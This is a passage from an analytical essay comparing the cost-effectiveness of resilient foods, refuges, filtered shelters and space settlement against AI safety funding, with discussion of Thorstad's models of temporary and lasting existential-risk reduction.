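Denkenberger and colleagues used the last years of the Cold War to estimate the moral hazard. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase of roughly 1,000%. Arsenals then shrank by about 20%, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, gave the research as one reason. The surplus weapons would have hit less populated places, so the authors estimated that the cuts reduced potential damage by about 10%. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives 0.01, so they concluded that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the foods' benefit. The survey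 version uses 4% to allow for error. Sandberg used 0.4%, because the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

This is thin evidence, since it comes from a single episode and concerns the size of arsenals, not the willingness to use them. It also understates how sensitive the result is to the chance of war. The foods prevent only part of a war's long-term damage, so any additional war still does some. Suppose they prevent a share *m* of the damage and preparing them raises the chance of war by a proportion *x*. Expected damage is then multiplied by (1 + *x*)(1 − *m*).

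With *m* at 30%, as in the survey version, a 1% rise in the chance of war cancels about 2.3% of the benefit, and the preparations would do more harm than good only if they raised that chance by more than 43%. With Sandberg's 20%, the figures are 4% and 25%. Increases that large seem unlikely, because someone with minutes to decide whether to launch missiles will probably not be thinking about these foods. Moral hazard is therefore a reason to lower the estimate, perhaps by more than the paper does, but it doesn't come close to reversing the case for the foods.

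### What the evaluators disputed

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, asked three people to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Bates, Hanea and Janzwood gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100 (summarised in Taylor 2023, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). Bates, who works on cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the lowest rating and the most detailed criticism, but said he would be surprised to read another paper of such potential importance to global priorities.

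He objected most strongly to the cost. As he read the proposal, $86 million would prevent about 40% of the effect of a nuclear war, which he called "prima facie absurd". The estimate seemed to cover inventing the foods but not spreading the knowledge or obtaining the raw materials, and it was based on the assumption that supply chains would survive the war. Denkenberger and colleagues had defended the figure by noting that one centre in the main international network for crop research costs $20 million to $50 million a year, and that a pilot plant for a new industrial process typically costs $1 million to $20 million.

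In their reply to Bates, the authors agreed that the estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it, but added that it was only meant to cover work done before a disaster. The higher estimate weakens the result, though less than Bates feared. If the benefits stay the same, the average dollar spent on the programme remains ahead of AI safety research until the programme costs about $400 million in Sandberg's version, or about $1.6 billion in the survey version.

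Bates also questioned the value of the first dollar. If the money buys an invention, the early dollars achieve nothing until someone completes it, like money spent on half a refuge. The authors answered that the work comes in stages and that cheap early research makes later success more likely. For example, they had recently made progress in working out which foods could feed many people at low cost. This answer is fair for research but weaker for pilot plants, and it doesn't establish that returns follow a logarithmic curve, which the authors had not tested against any other.

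Bates also objected to using AI safety as the comparison. If AI safety research were nearly worthless, foods of modest value would look extremely cost-effective beside it. He wanted both measured against doing nothing, which he suspected might work better than the authors supposed, at least for the smaller shocks. He reasoned that if resilient foods were cheap enough for poor people to buy in a crisis, companies should see a chance to profit and develop them without charity.

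The authors replied that their median estimate for the foods was 500 basis points per $1 billion, or $2 million per basis point. They said this was 10,000 times better than the $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, that Ajeya Cotra had discussed. This is an outside comparison, but Cotra's figure was a very lenient standard. The authors didn't answer the point about companies.

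Hanea, a specialist in risk analysis, asked whether the two halves of the model were independent, and the authors agreed that they were not. Armies might connect AI systems to nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war could destroy the factories that make AI chips. A war might also delay advanced AI by decades, which would change the value of safety research in ways the model doesn't include.

Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper alone. The authors said they had never meant to propose that, only to show that the foods deserved additional money. They used AI safety as a benchmark because its supporters already accepted it. But a funder with a fixed budget would have to take the additional money from other work, such as AI safety.

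### The same method applied to a loss of industry

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) applies the same method to catastrophes that shut down electricity without blocking the sun. The cause could be a severe solar storm, nuclear weapons exploded high above the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic so deadly that power workers stayed at home. Farms would lose fertiliser and machinery, and cities would lose deliveries.

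The proposed preparations are cheap, at about $30 million in one version of the model and $50 million in the other. About $5 million would buy ten shortwave radio stations able to reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers with backup power, enough for 80% of the world's people to reach a receiver within a day without motor vehicles. The rest would fund relocation plans and tested instructions for tasks like purifying water, making hand tools and converting cars so that animals can pull them.

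This time the two versions disagreed. One used a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, taken after a presentation on the subject. It gave 88% confidence that the 30 millionth dollar spent on preparations would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety, while the version using Sandberg's inputs gave 50%. The ratios were further apart, at 20 and 0.05. The poll implied that the preparations would prevent 40% of the long-term harm from a global loss of industry, while Sandberg thought they would prevent 3%.

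Averaged over the whole programme, the preparations beat AI safety in 76% of the draws using Sandberg's inputs, but they achieved only a fifth as much on average because AI safety occasionally did enormously better. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should choose AI safety here, despite the 76% figure. The same caution applies to the percentages in the food study, although the ratios there happen to favour the same option as the percentages.

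The first new dollar still did well in both versions, with ratios of 5,000 and 20. Modest spending on either kind of preparation therefore has much more support than a full programme. Researchers now tend to treat the two problems together. For example, *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a 2025 review by García Martínez et al., covers both a loss of sunlight and a loss of infrastructure.

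### An outside estimate a hundred times less favourable

Marie Buhl, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, made her own estimate in *Speedrun* in autumn 2022. It considers a series of large pilot projects, costing $10 million to $100 million, that would show how quickly people could expand the production of resilient foods. She estimated a cost of about $260 million per basis point and gave a rough 70% confidence interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The central estimate meets her organisation's looser funding bar of $500 million but not its stricter one of $100 million.

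Buhl had no stake in the answer, but her estimate is weak. She spent about 10 hours on the first draft and another 5 to 10 revising it after ALLFED's staff commented. She had no background in the natural sciences and warned that the estimate was likely to be very inaccurate. Her results varied so much that she ran the calculation 11 times and took the median, excluding any run that produced a negative price.

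Buhl reckoned that ALLFED's estimates were about 100 times as optimistic as hers. They disagreed most about what happens after a war. Buhl thought a full-scale nuclear war had a 0.12 to 2% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, partly because she thought a nuclear war had only about an 11% chance of causing a nuclear winter. The ranges in the survey version ran from 1 to 90%. She also ignored the smaller food shocks, which account for about half the benefit in the survey version and almost none in Sandberg's. She was perhaps two to five times less hopeful that the work would succeed.

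Buhl's view of the damage from a war would be enough to change the ranking. If Sandberg had put the loss at 0.5%, near the middle of Buhl's range on a logarithmic scale, instead of 7%, the benefit would have been one-fourteenth as large. The first new dollar spent on the foods would still achieve about seven times as much as one spent on AI safety, but the average dollar would achieve only 0.7 times as much, and the 100 millionth about 0.3 times. Whether to spend $1 million or $100 million on the foods therefore depends mainly on whether civilisation would recover from a nuclear war, which more research on the foods can't settle.

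Buhl considered the downsides limited, but Vasco Grilo of ALLFED disagreed in a comment on *Speedrun*. He estimated that protecting the whole world from such food shocks until 2100 would raise humanity's future potential by about 38 basis points, with a range from a loss of 74 to a gain of 201. He also found that, for 59 of the 145 countries he studied, protecting that country alone would do harm in expectation, because he assumed that the long-term future would go worse if countries with low scores on social and economic measures had more influence after the catastrophe. That assumption is a poor basis for deciding who gets food, and Grilo said he was very unsure about it.

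### Does the ranking still hold in 2026?

In 2026 Denkenberger defended the comparison in a comment on *Introducing Impact List*, the ranking of philanthropists that prices AI safety at $120 million per basis point. He pointed out that the median in his own papers was about $250 million for the three billionth dollar, so the two sources roughly agreed. The website's estimate for ALLFED was much less favourable, at $780 million per basis point. This was Buhl's figure, adjusted on the assumption that an ordinary donation would achieve a third as much per dollar as her pilots. Denkenberger thought the adjustment should go the other way, because ALLFED had received little money and was now running cheaper pilots, such as growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions.

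He accepted that the figures for the first new dollar were out of date, because ALLFED had since spent more. But he thought the case for a large programme had hardly changed relative to AI safety. Advanced AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner, but far more than $3 billion would go into making it safe, which lowered the value of another dollar there. The war in Ukraine and the destabilising effects of AI had raised the yearly risk of nuclear war. He conceded that if early AI ended the danger of nuclear war, the foods would be useful for fewer years.

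The model can roughly account for these changes. Suppose that advanced AI arrives in five years and that nuclear war then stops being a threat, either because AI has made the world safer or because it has destroyed humanity. The useful life of the research falls from 20 years to 5 in the survey version and from 75 to 5 in Sandberg's, which divides the benefits by 4 and 15 respectively. Over those five years, AI safety grants at the 2026 rate would total about $9 billion, three times the total assumed in the paper, so another dollar for AI safety would do a third as much.

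In the survey version, the 100 millionth dollar spent on the foods then achieves about 4.5 times as much as a dollar for AI safety, compared with 6 before, so Denkenberger's claim is still well supported. In Sandberg's version the ratio falls from about 4 to 0.8, which makes AI safety the slightly better use of money. Doubling the yearly risk of nuclear war would make the foods the better use again, but doubling the risk from AI would cancel that out. Counting what AI companies spend on their own safety staff would strengthen the case for the foods, while the years needed to complete the research would weaken it.

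Buhl's estimate worsens the most, because she counted the benefits over the rest of the century. If the foods had 5 years to be useful instead of 78, her estimated cost would rise from $260 million per basis point to about $4 billion. AI safety would cost about $750 million per basis point if Denkenberger's median tripled along with the field's spending. On those figures, the pilots would no longer be worth funding ahead of AI safety, unless nuclear war remained a danger after advanced AI arrived.

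## Refuges, bunkers and settlements beyond Earth

Resilient foods could keep billions of people alive through a catastrophe, while a refuge would protect perhaps a few hundred, so that they could restart civilisation if everyone else died or failed to recover. A refuge therefore costs a great deal per life saved, and the case for building one rests mostly on the generations who would descend from its occupants.

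Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. Splitting the last condition in two gives the reduction in existential risk as a product of four probabilities:

P(C) × P(N | C) × P(S | C, N) × P(R | C, N, S)

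C means that a catastrophe strikes while the refuge is in use. N means that nobody outside the refuge would rebuild civilisation, not even people in existing bunkers, in submarines or on remote islands. S means that the people inside survive, and R means that they find a world they can live in and rebuild civilisation. The vertical bar means "given that".

The probabilities need to be conditional because meeting one condition can make others less likely. A disaster severe enough to kill everyone outside the refuge is also more likely to kill the people inside, or to leave land that can't support them. Someone who estimates the four probabilities separately and multiplies them will probably overrate the refuge.

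### Too little damage or too much

Beckstead reviewed the catastrophes other writers had proposed and found few in which a refuge would help. A hostile AI could easily destroy the refuge too. Earthquakes and hurricanes leave far too many survivors for a refuge to matter. Even an all-out nuclear war would leave many people alive at first. A 1979 US government report estimated that it would kill 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of Russians within 30 days.

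That left two cases in which the occupants might be the only survivors. One was a pandemic that someone had engineered to kill everybody, and the other was the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. Beckstead doubted that either could reach everyone outside.

Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), use asteroids to show that refuges might matter only in a narrow range of catastrophes. They assume that a refuge would be decisive if an asteroid about 10 km across hit the Earth. Asteroids of 1 km are about 30 times as common, and those of 100 km about a thirtieth as common. On those figures, 97% of impacts would do too little damage for a refuge to matter, 3% would do enough for it to be decisive, and 0.1% would do too much for it to help. Turchin and Green admit that other catastrophes may not follow this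 pattern. They also think Beckstead underestimated engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination, which new technology could make much more likely.

Refuges could protect against disasters that nobody has thought of, which is a better argument for them than any particular disaster. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, points out that engineers protect nuclear plants by adding independent barriers that work whatever the cause of a failure, rather than trying to foresee every way a plant could fail. A refuge could be a barrier of this kind. A working group at Rethink Priorities, which included Linch, similarly thought that refuges could be unusually effective against a broad range of dangers, as long as no hostile agent was causing the danger.

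Beckstead replied that the reasons refuges fail against known disasters would probably apply to unknown ones too. His argument is reasonable, but it only makes a refuge unlikely to be decisive, and even a small chance may justify building one if it is cheap.

### The people who would survive anyway

The world already has many accidental refuges. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, with four and a half months of food. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, whose crews could stay underwater for more than 90 days. Beckstead also counts more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who have little exposure to outside diseases and do not depend on modern industry. A new refuge would make a difference only if none of these groups would have restored civilisation without it.

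Survival might not be enough, though, because a permanent failure to rebuild an advanced civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that industry grew out of a particular scientific and commercial culture in Europe, and might never have arisen without it. If he is right, isolated peoples could survive for a very long time without rebuilding such a civilisation. A refuge full of engineers and books would then provide skills and knowledge that they lack. Beckstead thought this might be the most plausible case for refuges after a period of intense destruction, though he noted that even engineers might fail.

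In a famine, a refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the world's remaining grain and livestock, so its advantage would be isolation. If hungry people fought over the remaining food or shared it so evenly that everyone starved, a secret refuge might be the only place with enough to last. But an armed group that seized a few grain elevators could survive in the same way. After a collapse of social order, a refuge's occupants would benefit from already having food, tools and skills in one place and knowing how to work together.

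Whole regions can also act as refuges. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2023) studied China and Western Australia, which both kept COVID-19 largely out for two years. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) concludes from this that a refuge may not need to be remote or exotic. COVID-19 was far too mild to test whether borders would hold against a pathogen designed to cross them. But if there is a chance they would, preparing a region's borders could protect millions of people who already have farms, factories and universities.

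### What the designs cost

Jebari proposed an underground refuge for about 150 people aged 18 to 40, with a nuclear reactor, indoor farms and supplies for decades. It would need occupants at all times, because anyone who entered after a slow-acting disease had begun to spread might bring it in. The government would pick occupants at random, as it picks jurors, quarantine them for a few weeks and replace them every year or so. If something such as a crash in world share prices set off an alarm, a lock might hold the doors shut for a while so that nobody rushed out to find their family.

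He estimated the cost by comparing the refuge to an Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion, but he acknowledged that the refuge might cost ten times as much. This is a guess, since a submarine doesn't have to grow food for decades and its price doesn't include digging.

Turchin and Green would use the submarines themselves as refuges. An Ohio-class vessel carries 24 missiles weighing 1,416 tonnes in all. The same weight of supplies would last 155 people five years at 5 kg each per day, and a submarine can go about that long without a major overhaul in port. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, treat complete independence from the Earth's surface as the ideal for any refuge. That independence is hard to achieve underground because the heat from occupants and machines has to be removed, whereas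 the sea cools a submarine.

The submarine estimates below come from Turchin and Green, and the other two from Jebari:

| Refuge | Cost | People | Time it could last alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, tools and more women on existing military submarines | $1 million to $100 million | About 1,000 | 4 months |
| One old submarine, refitted | About $1 billion | 100 to 300 | 6 months |
| One new, purpose-built submarine | $2 billion | 200 to 500 | 2 years or more |
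| A giant submarine "ark" | $20 billion to $100 billion | 2,000 to 5,000 | 10 to 100 years |
| Underground refuge | $2 billion to $20 billion | About 150 | Decades |
| Moon colony | $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year | 80 | Unknown |

The cheapest option is to adapt submarines, because navies already pay for them and a funder would buy only the additions that might let a crew found a settlement. Remote islands would also be cheap to adapt, since many already have research stations, and *Islands as refuges for surviving* treats them as another "plan B". Converting a station would cost a tiny fraction of what a Moon base would, though it would probably help in fewer than 1% of possible catastrophes.

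### A refuge's price per basis point

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe in which a refuge could help during its lifetime, and a 5% chance that humanity would then recover only because of the refuge. The 5% could combine a 20% chance that nobody outside would rebuild, a 50% chance that the occupants survive and a 50% chance that the survivors rebuild. The refuge would then reduce existential risk by 1% of 5%, which is 0.05 percentage points, or five basis points. At a price of $2 billion, it would cost $400 million per basis point.

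That price meets the $500 million bar used for screening large projects. It is within the range Linch discussed, but above the $300 million he would pay for something urgent. It also exceeds the $120 million per basis point that *Introducing Impact List* uses for AI safety, and is about 15 times NunoSempere's median for past AI safety research.

If staff and maintenance cost another $50 million a year for 30 years, the price would rise to $700 million per basis point, above the $500 million limit.

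A second refuge would also be worth less than the first. On these inputs, each refuge succeeds in a quarter of the cases where nobody outside would rebuild. If the two succeed or fail independently, the second adds three-quarters as much benefit as the first, because it helps only when the first fails. It then removes 3.75 basis points of risk, at about $533 million per basis point. If both have the same design flaw, the second adds almost nothing.

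Cost estimates for a real bunker against biological catastrophes vary far more. Early ones ranged from $100 million to $300 million, and a later one, which included about 20 years of operation, ranged from $200 million to $20 billion. People disagree even more about the danger. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, put the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe between 2023 and 2100 at about 0.01%. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who was running Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2025, put it at 1 to 3% in our lifetimes.

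Suppose that a bunker costs $400 million and would halve the risk for 20 years. On the superforecasters' figure, reducing the risk by one basis point would cost about $3 billion, close to NunoSempere's upper limit. If the risk to 2100 is 2%, it would cost about $15 million, which is less than his median for AI safety research. But halving the risk is a generous assumption. If the bunker has only a 5% chance of being decisive, as in the earlier example, the costs per basis point rise to about $30 billion and $150 million.

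Beckstead suspected that conventional biosecurity, nuclear security, and stockpiles or trials of resilient foods would do more good than refuges, though he didn't argue this in detail. Turchin and Green largely agree, even though they want refuges. They warn that an expensive submarine fleet could take money from biosafety and AI safety, and that a new design might take 10 to 30 years to complete, by which time different dangers could have made it obsolete. Their case for refuges is strongest for cheap changes to existing submarines.

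### Filtered tents and mirror bacteria

The newest shelters are much cheaper than bunkers, partly because their designers have concentrated on one threat, mirror bacteria. These hypothetical microbes would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognise them and natural predators might not eat them, so they could spread through air, soil and water. This would weaken Beckstead's argument about isolated peoples. He thought infecting them all would take a special effort, but bacteria living in the environment might reach them without one.

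The proposed shelter is a plastic tent inside a larger building. Fans blow air in through several filters in a row and keep the pressure inside higher than outside, so air leaks out instead of in. RAND, a policy research organisation, also chose filtered, pressurised shelters, along with fully enclosed suits, as its worked example of protection from an airborne pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment.

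To keep the chance of even one microbe getting through in a year to about 1%, the filters could let in no more than one particle in 10¹⁴. Air in a dust storm can carry about ten million microbes per cubic metre, and four people would need somewhat less than 100,000 cubic metres of air a year, so the filters would have to handle up to 10¹² microbes. When the Los Alamos laboratory tested filters in series on plutonium dust, one particle in 10¹² got through on average and one in 10¹⁰ at worst. At those rates, between one and 100 microbes would enter the tent each year. The designers are fairly certain that better filtration can meet the requirement, but they are extrapolating.

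Materials for a six-person tent shelter, including power, a year's food and a protective suit, would cost about $46,000, or less than $8,000 per person. Manufacturers could wait to build the shelters until the threat appeared, since the parts are ordinary and a mirror-life catastrophe would probably unfold slowly. Until then, a funder would have to pay only for testing and a production plan. If that cost $10 million, it would need to reduce existential risk by a fiftieth of a basis point to meet the bar of $500 million per basis point.

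Critics of the design worry about its reliability. A torn wall or a failed battery could kill everyone inside, and each trip outdoors would be dangerous because even the best suits protect far less well than the filters. A harder problem is that the bacteria might never go away. The shelters would then only give people time to find a way of living outside, and the occupants would eventually die if nobody found one.

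Snyder-Beattie's broader plan includes protective equipment, buildings hardened against pathogens, early detection and rapid medical treatment. His team thinks it could cut biological risk by at least half. Most of the plan aims to keep society running. If it succeeded, many more people would survive outside any refuge, so the refuge would be less likely to be decisive. A funder who expects the plan to work should therefore pay less for a bunker.

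### Settling the Moon or Mars

The best-known plan for a refuge in space is Elon Musk's, which Turchin and Green describe as moving a million people to Mars as a "backup drive" for humanity. Jebari considered a Moon colony of 80 people, which he took to be the fewest who could repopulate the Earth. He started from a 2009 estimate that a base for four would cost $35 billion to build and $7.35 billion a year to run, and multiplied by 20. His estimate excludes the cost of developing a rocket to land on the Moon and of the industry the colony would need to support itself. Jebari thought the true cost might be two or three times as high.

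Even on his lower figures, building the colony and running it for 30 years would cost $5.2 trillion. To meet a bar of $500 million per basis point, it would have to remove 10,400 basis points of risk, which is impossible because certain extinction is only 10,000. Reusable rockets have cut launch prices since 2009, so the estimate may be far too high. But even if everything cost a tenth as much, the colony would have to remove more than ten percentage points of risk, about as much as the total risk this century at the low end of the range Bostrom reports.

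The colony would also protect nobody until it could survive without supplies from Earth. The International Space Station cost more than $100 billion, and Turchin and Green say it can support six people for three months. Nobody knows whether children would grow up healthy in low gravity. Jebari didn't expect a colony to be feasible for decades, but thought governments could build an underground refuge at short notice with existing technology. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Zach Weinersmith argues that settling space won't help with threats to civilisation any time soon, unless AI becomes extremely capable.

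A self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth would still protect against threats that a refuge on Earth could not. It would survive an asteroid that sterilised the Earth's surface, or mirror bacteria that made the Earth permanently uninhabitable. A voyage to Mars takes eight or nine months, so most infections would become apparent before the passengers arrived. The settlers would also maintain this protection by living their ordinary lives, so it could last as long as the settlement did. A powerful hostile AI, however, could probably follow people to Mars.

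Critics argue that most other disasters, however severe, would probably leave Earth easier to live on than Mars, with thicker air, more water and the gravity that human bodies need. Anyone who could build a self-sufficient town on Mars could build one in Antarctica for much less and repair it more easily.

Settlement might still be worth paying for on other grounds. Baum and his co-authors suggest adding refuges to space missions that governments or companies would run anyway for science, politics or profit. This would also avoid the problem, described in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, that everyone wants to avoid extinction but nobody wants to pay an outsized share of the cost.

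A funder concerned with existential risk would then have to justify only the extra cost. Suppose space agencies have already decided to pay for a Moon base, and another $1 billion would let its crew live for ten years without new supplies and then return to Earth. The addition would meet the bar of $500 million per basis point if it reduced existential risk by two basis points. But it would have to compete with a $1 billion submarine, whose crew could return without a rocket.

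## Temporary and lasting reductions in risk

A refuge protects people only while someone maintains it. Most conventional work also lowers risk only for a while, because treaties lapse, equipment wears out and researchers retire. A world authority able to stop any dangerous project, or a human population spread across the solar system, might lower the risk in every later century. The possibility of such a lasting reduction is the best general argument for drastic measures. If the argument is right, a drastic measure could be worth funding even when conventional work reduces this century's risk far more per dollar.

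The argument also means that the funder again has to consider the value of the future, which cancels out only when two measures protect the same period. To compare protecting one century with protecting every century, the funder has to estimate how many centuries there are likely to be.

### How much permanence is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, extended a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same probability, *r*, of a catastrophe that causes extinction. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is:

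*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose that a measure cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in this century only, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all later ones, or *v*/*r* in total. The measure is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

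The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because the larger cut is more likely to save humanity but the expected future it saves is shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*, the value of one extra century.

If the measure cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, the value of the future rises from *v*/*r* − *v* to *v*/((1 − *f*)*r*) − *v*. The gain is *fv*/(*r*(1 − *f*)), which is 1/(*r*(1 − *f*)) times the value of the temporary cut. A lasting cut of 10% is therefore worth 5.6 times as much as a temporary one if the risk is 20% per century, and 111 times as much if the risk is 1%. A funder who accepts the model can pay up to that many times as much for a lasting cut as for a temporary one of the same size.

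If conventional work costs $100 million per basis point, cutting this century's risk by a thousandth costs $200 million when the risk is 20% but only $10 million when it is 1%, because a thousandth of a smaller risk is fewer basis points. Making such a small cut permanent multiplies its value by about 5 at the higher risk and about 100 at the lower, so the funder should pay no more than about $1 billion for the permanent cut at either level of risk.

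The multiples are higher if later centuries are worth more than this one, for example because more people are alive. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a lasting 10% cut in risk is worth about 11 times as much as the temporary cut when the risk is 20%, and about 233 times as much when it is 1%.

But all of these figures depend on the assumption that nobody would take the measure later. If people in the next century would set up the same world authority anyway, setting it up now adds only one century of protection and is worth no more than a temporary cut in risk of the same size. A lasting reduction justifies a greater sacrifice than a temporary one only if the opportunity might disappear or later generations would probably not take it.

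### Cumulative and background risk

Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this uses cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time over a very long period. To achieve Bostrom's cut, a measure must add a one in a hundred million chance that humanity lasts another billion years. For humanity to have even that chance, the risk in each of those ten million centuries can be no more than one or two in a million, but many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15 to 20%.

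A cut of the same size in this century's risk alone is worth far less. With Bostrom's population of a billion people, it would save about 1,000 lives in expectation if the risk in every later century were 1%, and 50 if it were 20%.

Thorstad's other objection concerns background risk, which comes from the dangers that a measure does not address. People saved from a pandemic may die in a nuclear war a century later. His main example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut biological risk by 1% in every century. In the most favourable of their three models, this cost between $0.13 and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. If the spending protected only one century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about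 $100 for the best global health charities. In the other two models, where biological risk is much lower, protection for one century cost at least $35,000 per year of life saved.

The $250 billion programme was only an illustration, so these prices are a poor guide to any real biosecurity project. Background risk matters when a funder is choosing between reducing existential risk and helping people alive today, or between temporary and lasting protection. It doesn't affect the choice between two projects that protect the same century, because it lowers the value of both in the same proportion.

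The same objections apply to drastic measures, probably more strongly, because the case for them depends on many centuries that nobody alive can control. According to *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's working paper, Ord puts the risk from natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at one in ten thousand over the next century, and the risk from all causes this century at one in six. Space settlement would reduce the risk from natural disasters more than any other. If those risks never changed, permanently removing the natural part would be worth 0.36% of the value of a century. Conventional work could achieve as much by cutting this century's risk by six basis points, which would cost $600 million at $100 million per basis point.

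A world authority might do much better because it could also act against engineered pathogens and dangerous AI. If it halved a risk of 20% in every century, the value of the future would rise from four centuries to nine. That gain of five centuries is ten times the gain from halving the risk in a single century.

### If the danger is temporary

The assumption that risk is constant may be badly wrong. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations that discover powerful technology enter a time of perils, when they either learn to limit its use or destroy themselves. In this view, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

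If the dangerous period lasts one century and the risk afterwards is *s* per century, the future after surviving it is worth *v*/*s* instead of *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by *f* is then worth *frv*/*s*. With a risk of 20% now and 0.1% later, a 10% cut is worth 20 centuries, 200 times what it would be worth if the risk stayed at 20%. The gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century throughout the dangerous period. All the figures except those in the one-century row come from *High risk, low reward*.

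| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If only one century is dangerous, and a lasting measure doesn't reduce the small risk that remains afterwards, its permanence adds no value. The funder should pay no more for it than for conventional work that reduces risk by the same amount this century. If the danger lasts two centuries, the lasting measure is worth about twice as much as the conventional work, and if the danger lasts five, about five times as much.

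The result changes if the measure also cuts the later risk. A lasting measure that lowered it from 0.1% to 0.09% would make the future about 11% longer on average and would again be worth 5.6 times as much as the temporary one. But the survivors could take such a measure themselves. At a risk of 0.1%, they could wait a century before settling another planet and lose very little, so the lasting benefit is a poor reason to divert money from research while the danger is highest.

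### Will the risk fall?

The 2022 working paper called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", while the later version concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. Pessimists think risk is high because of new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so without a further argument we might expect the risk to rise.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. *High risk, low reward* finds this hope too vague to assess as a whole, but considers parts of it. If nations united, for example, a country with 5% of the world's people would become part of a state that cared about twenty times as many people. Reducing risk might be twenty times as important to that state, but the hypothesis needs a much bigger change. Governments could also become more patient, although voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

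Thorstad thinks more highly of Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety, and under certain conditions the best use of resources drives risk towards zero. Thorstad answers that the worst dangers come from technology rather than consumption, and that work on safety can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. Countries may also fail to use their resources in the best way, since each would like the others to pay for safety.

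In his paper, Thorstad discusses AI as a source of danger, but he mentions only in a footnote that it might also end the time of perils. Some of his critics consider this possibility the main reason to expect the risk to fall. They think an AI system that reliably acted in humanity's interest could protect people from most other dangers, including hostile AI. In reply to Harris (2023), *Summary*, which outlines the paper, a commenter called Larks said that leaving this argument out had produced a strawman. Another commenter, titotal, thought that one paper couldn't settle everything and that an AI able to fix everything for ever was "severely unproven", but came to agree that the idea deserved more than a footnote. Thorstad had been more careful in the forum version of August 2022, where he explicitly limited his doubts to arguments that don't appeal to AI.

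*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that humanity faces the danger from superintelligent AI at most once, not every century. Either such AI is impossible, or people survive its arrival, or they don't. If they survive, much of today's risk will be over. This is a good objection to treating the total risk as constant, but it depends on later AI systems being no more dangerous than the first.

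Wei Dai, also replying to Harris, asked what could cause a risk of 10% per century for the rest of time. Once a civilisation has developed nearly all possible technology, it can build defences against every known threat without worrying that a new invention will defeat them. Dai put the chance of a threat with no affordable defence at perhaps 20%. He didn't say how long reaching that level of technology would take, and a dangerous period of 20 centuries would make today's work much less valuable.

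Commenters on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* disagreed about how surprising a fall in risk would be. One argued that risk was low for most of human history, so anyone who thinks it is high now has already accepted one large change, and a fall is no stranger than a permanent rise. Another pointed out that risk might also rise and fall repeatedly, a possibility the first commenter admitted missing. Thorstad noted that humanity can have a real chance of surviving forever only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If it started at 20% per century and halved every century, that chance would be about 65%.

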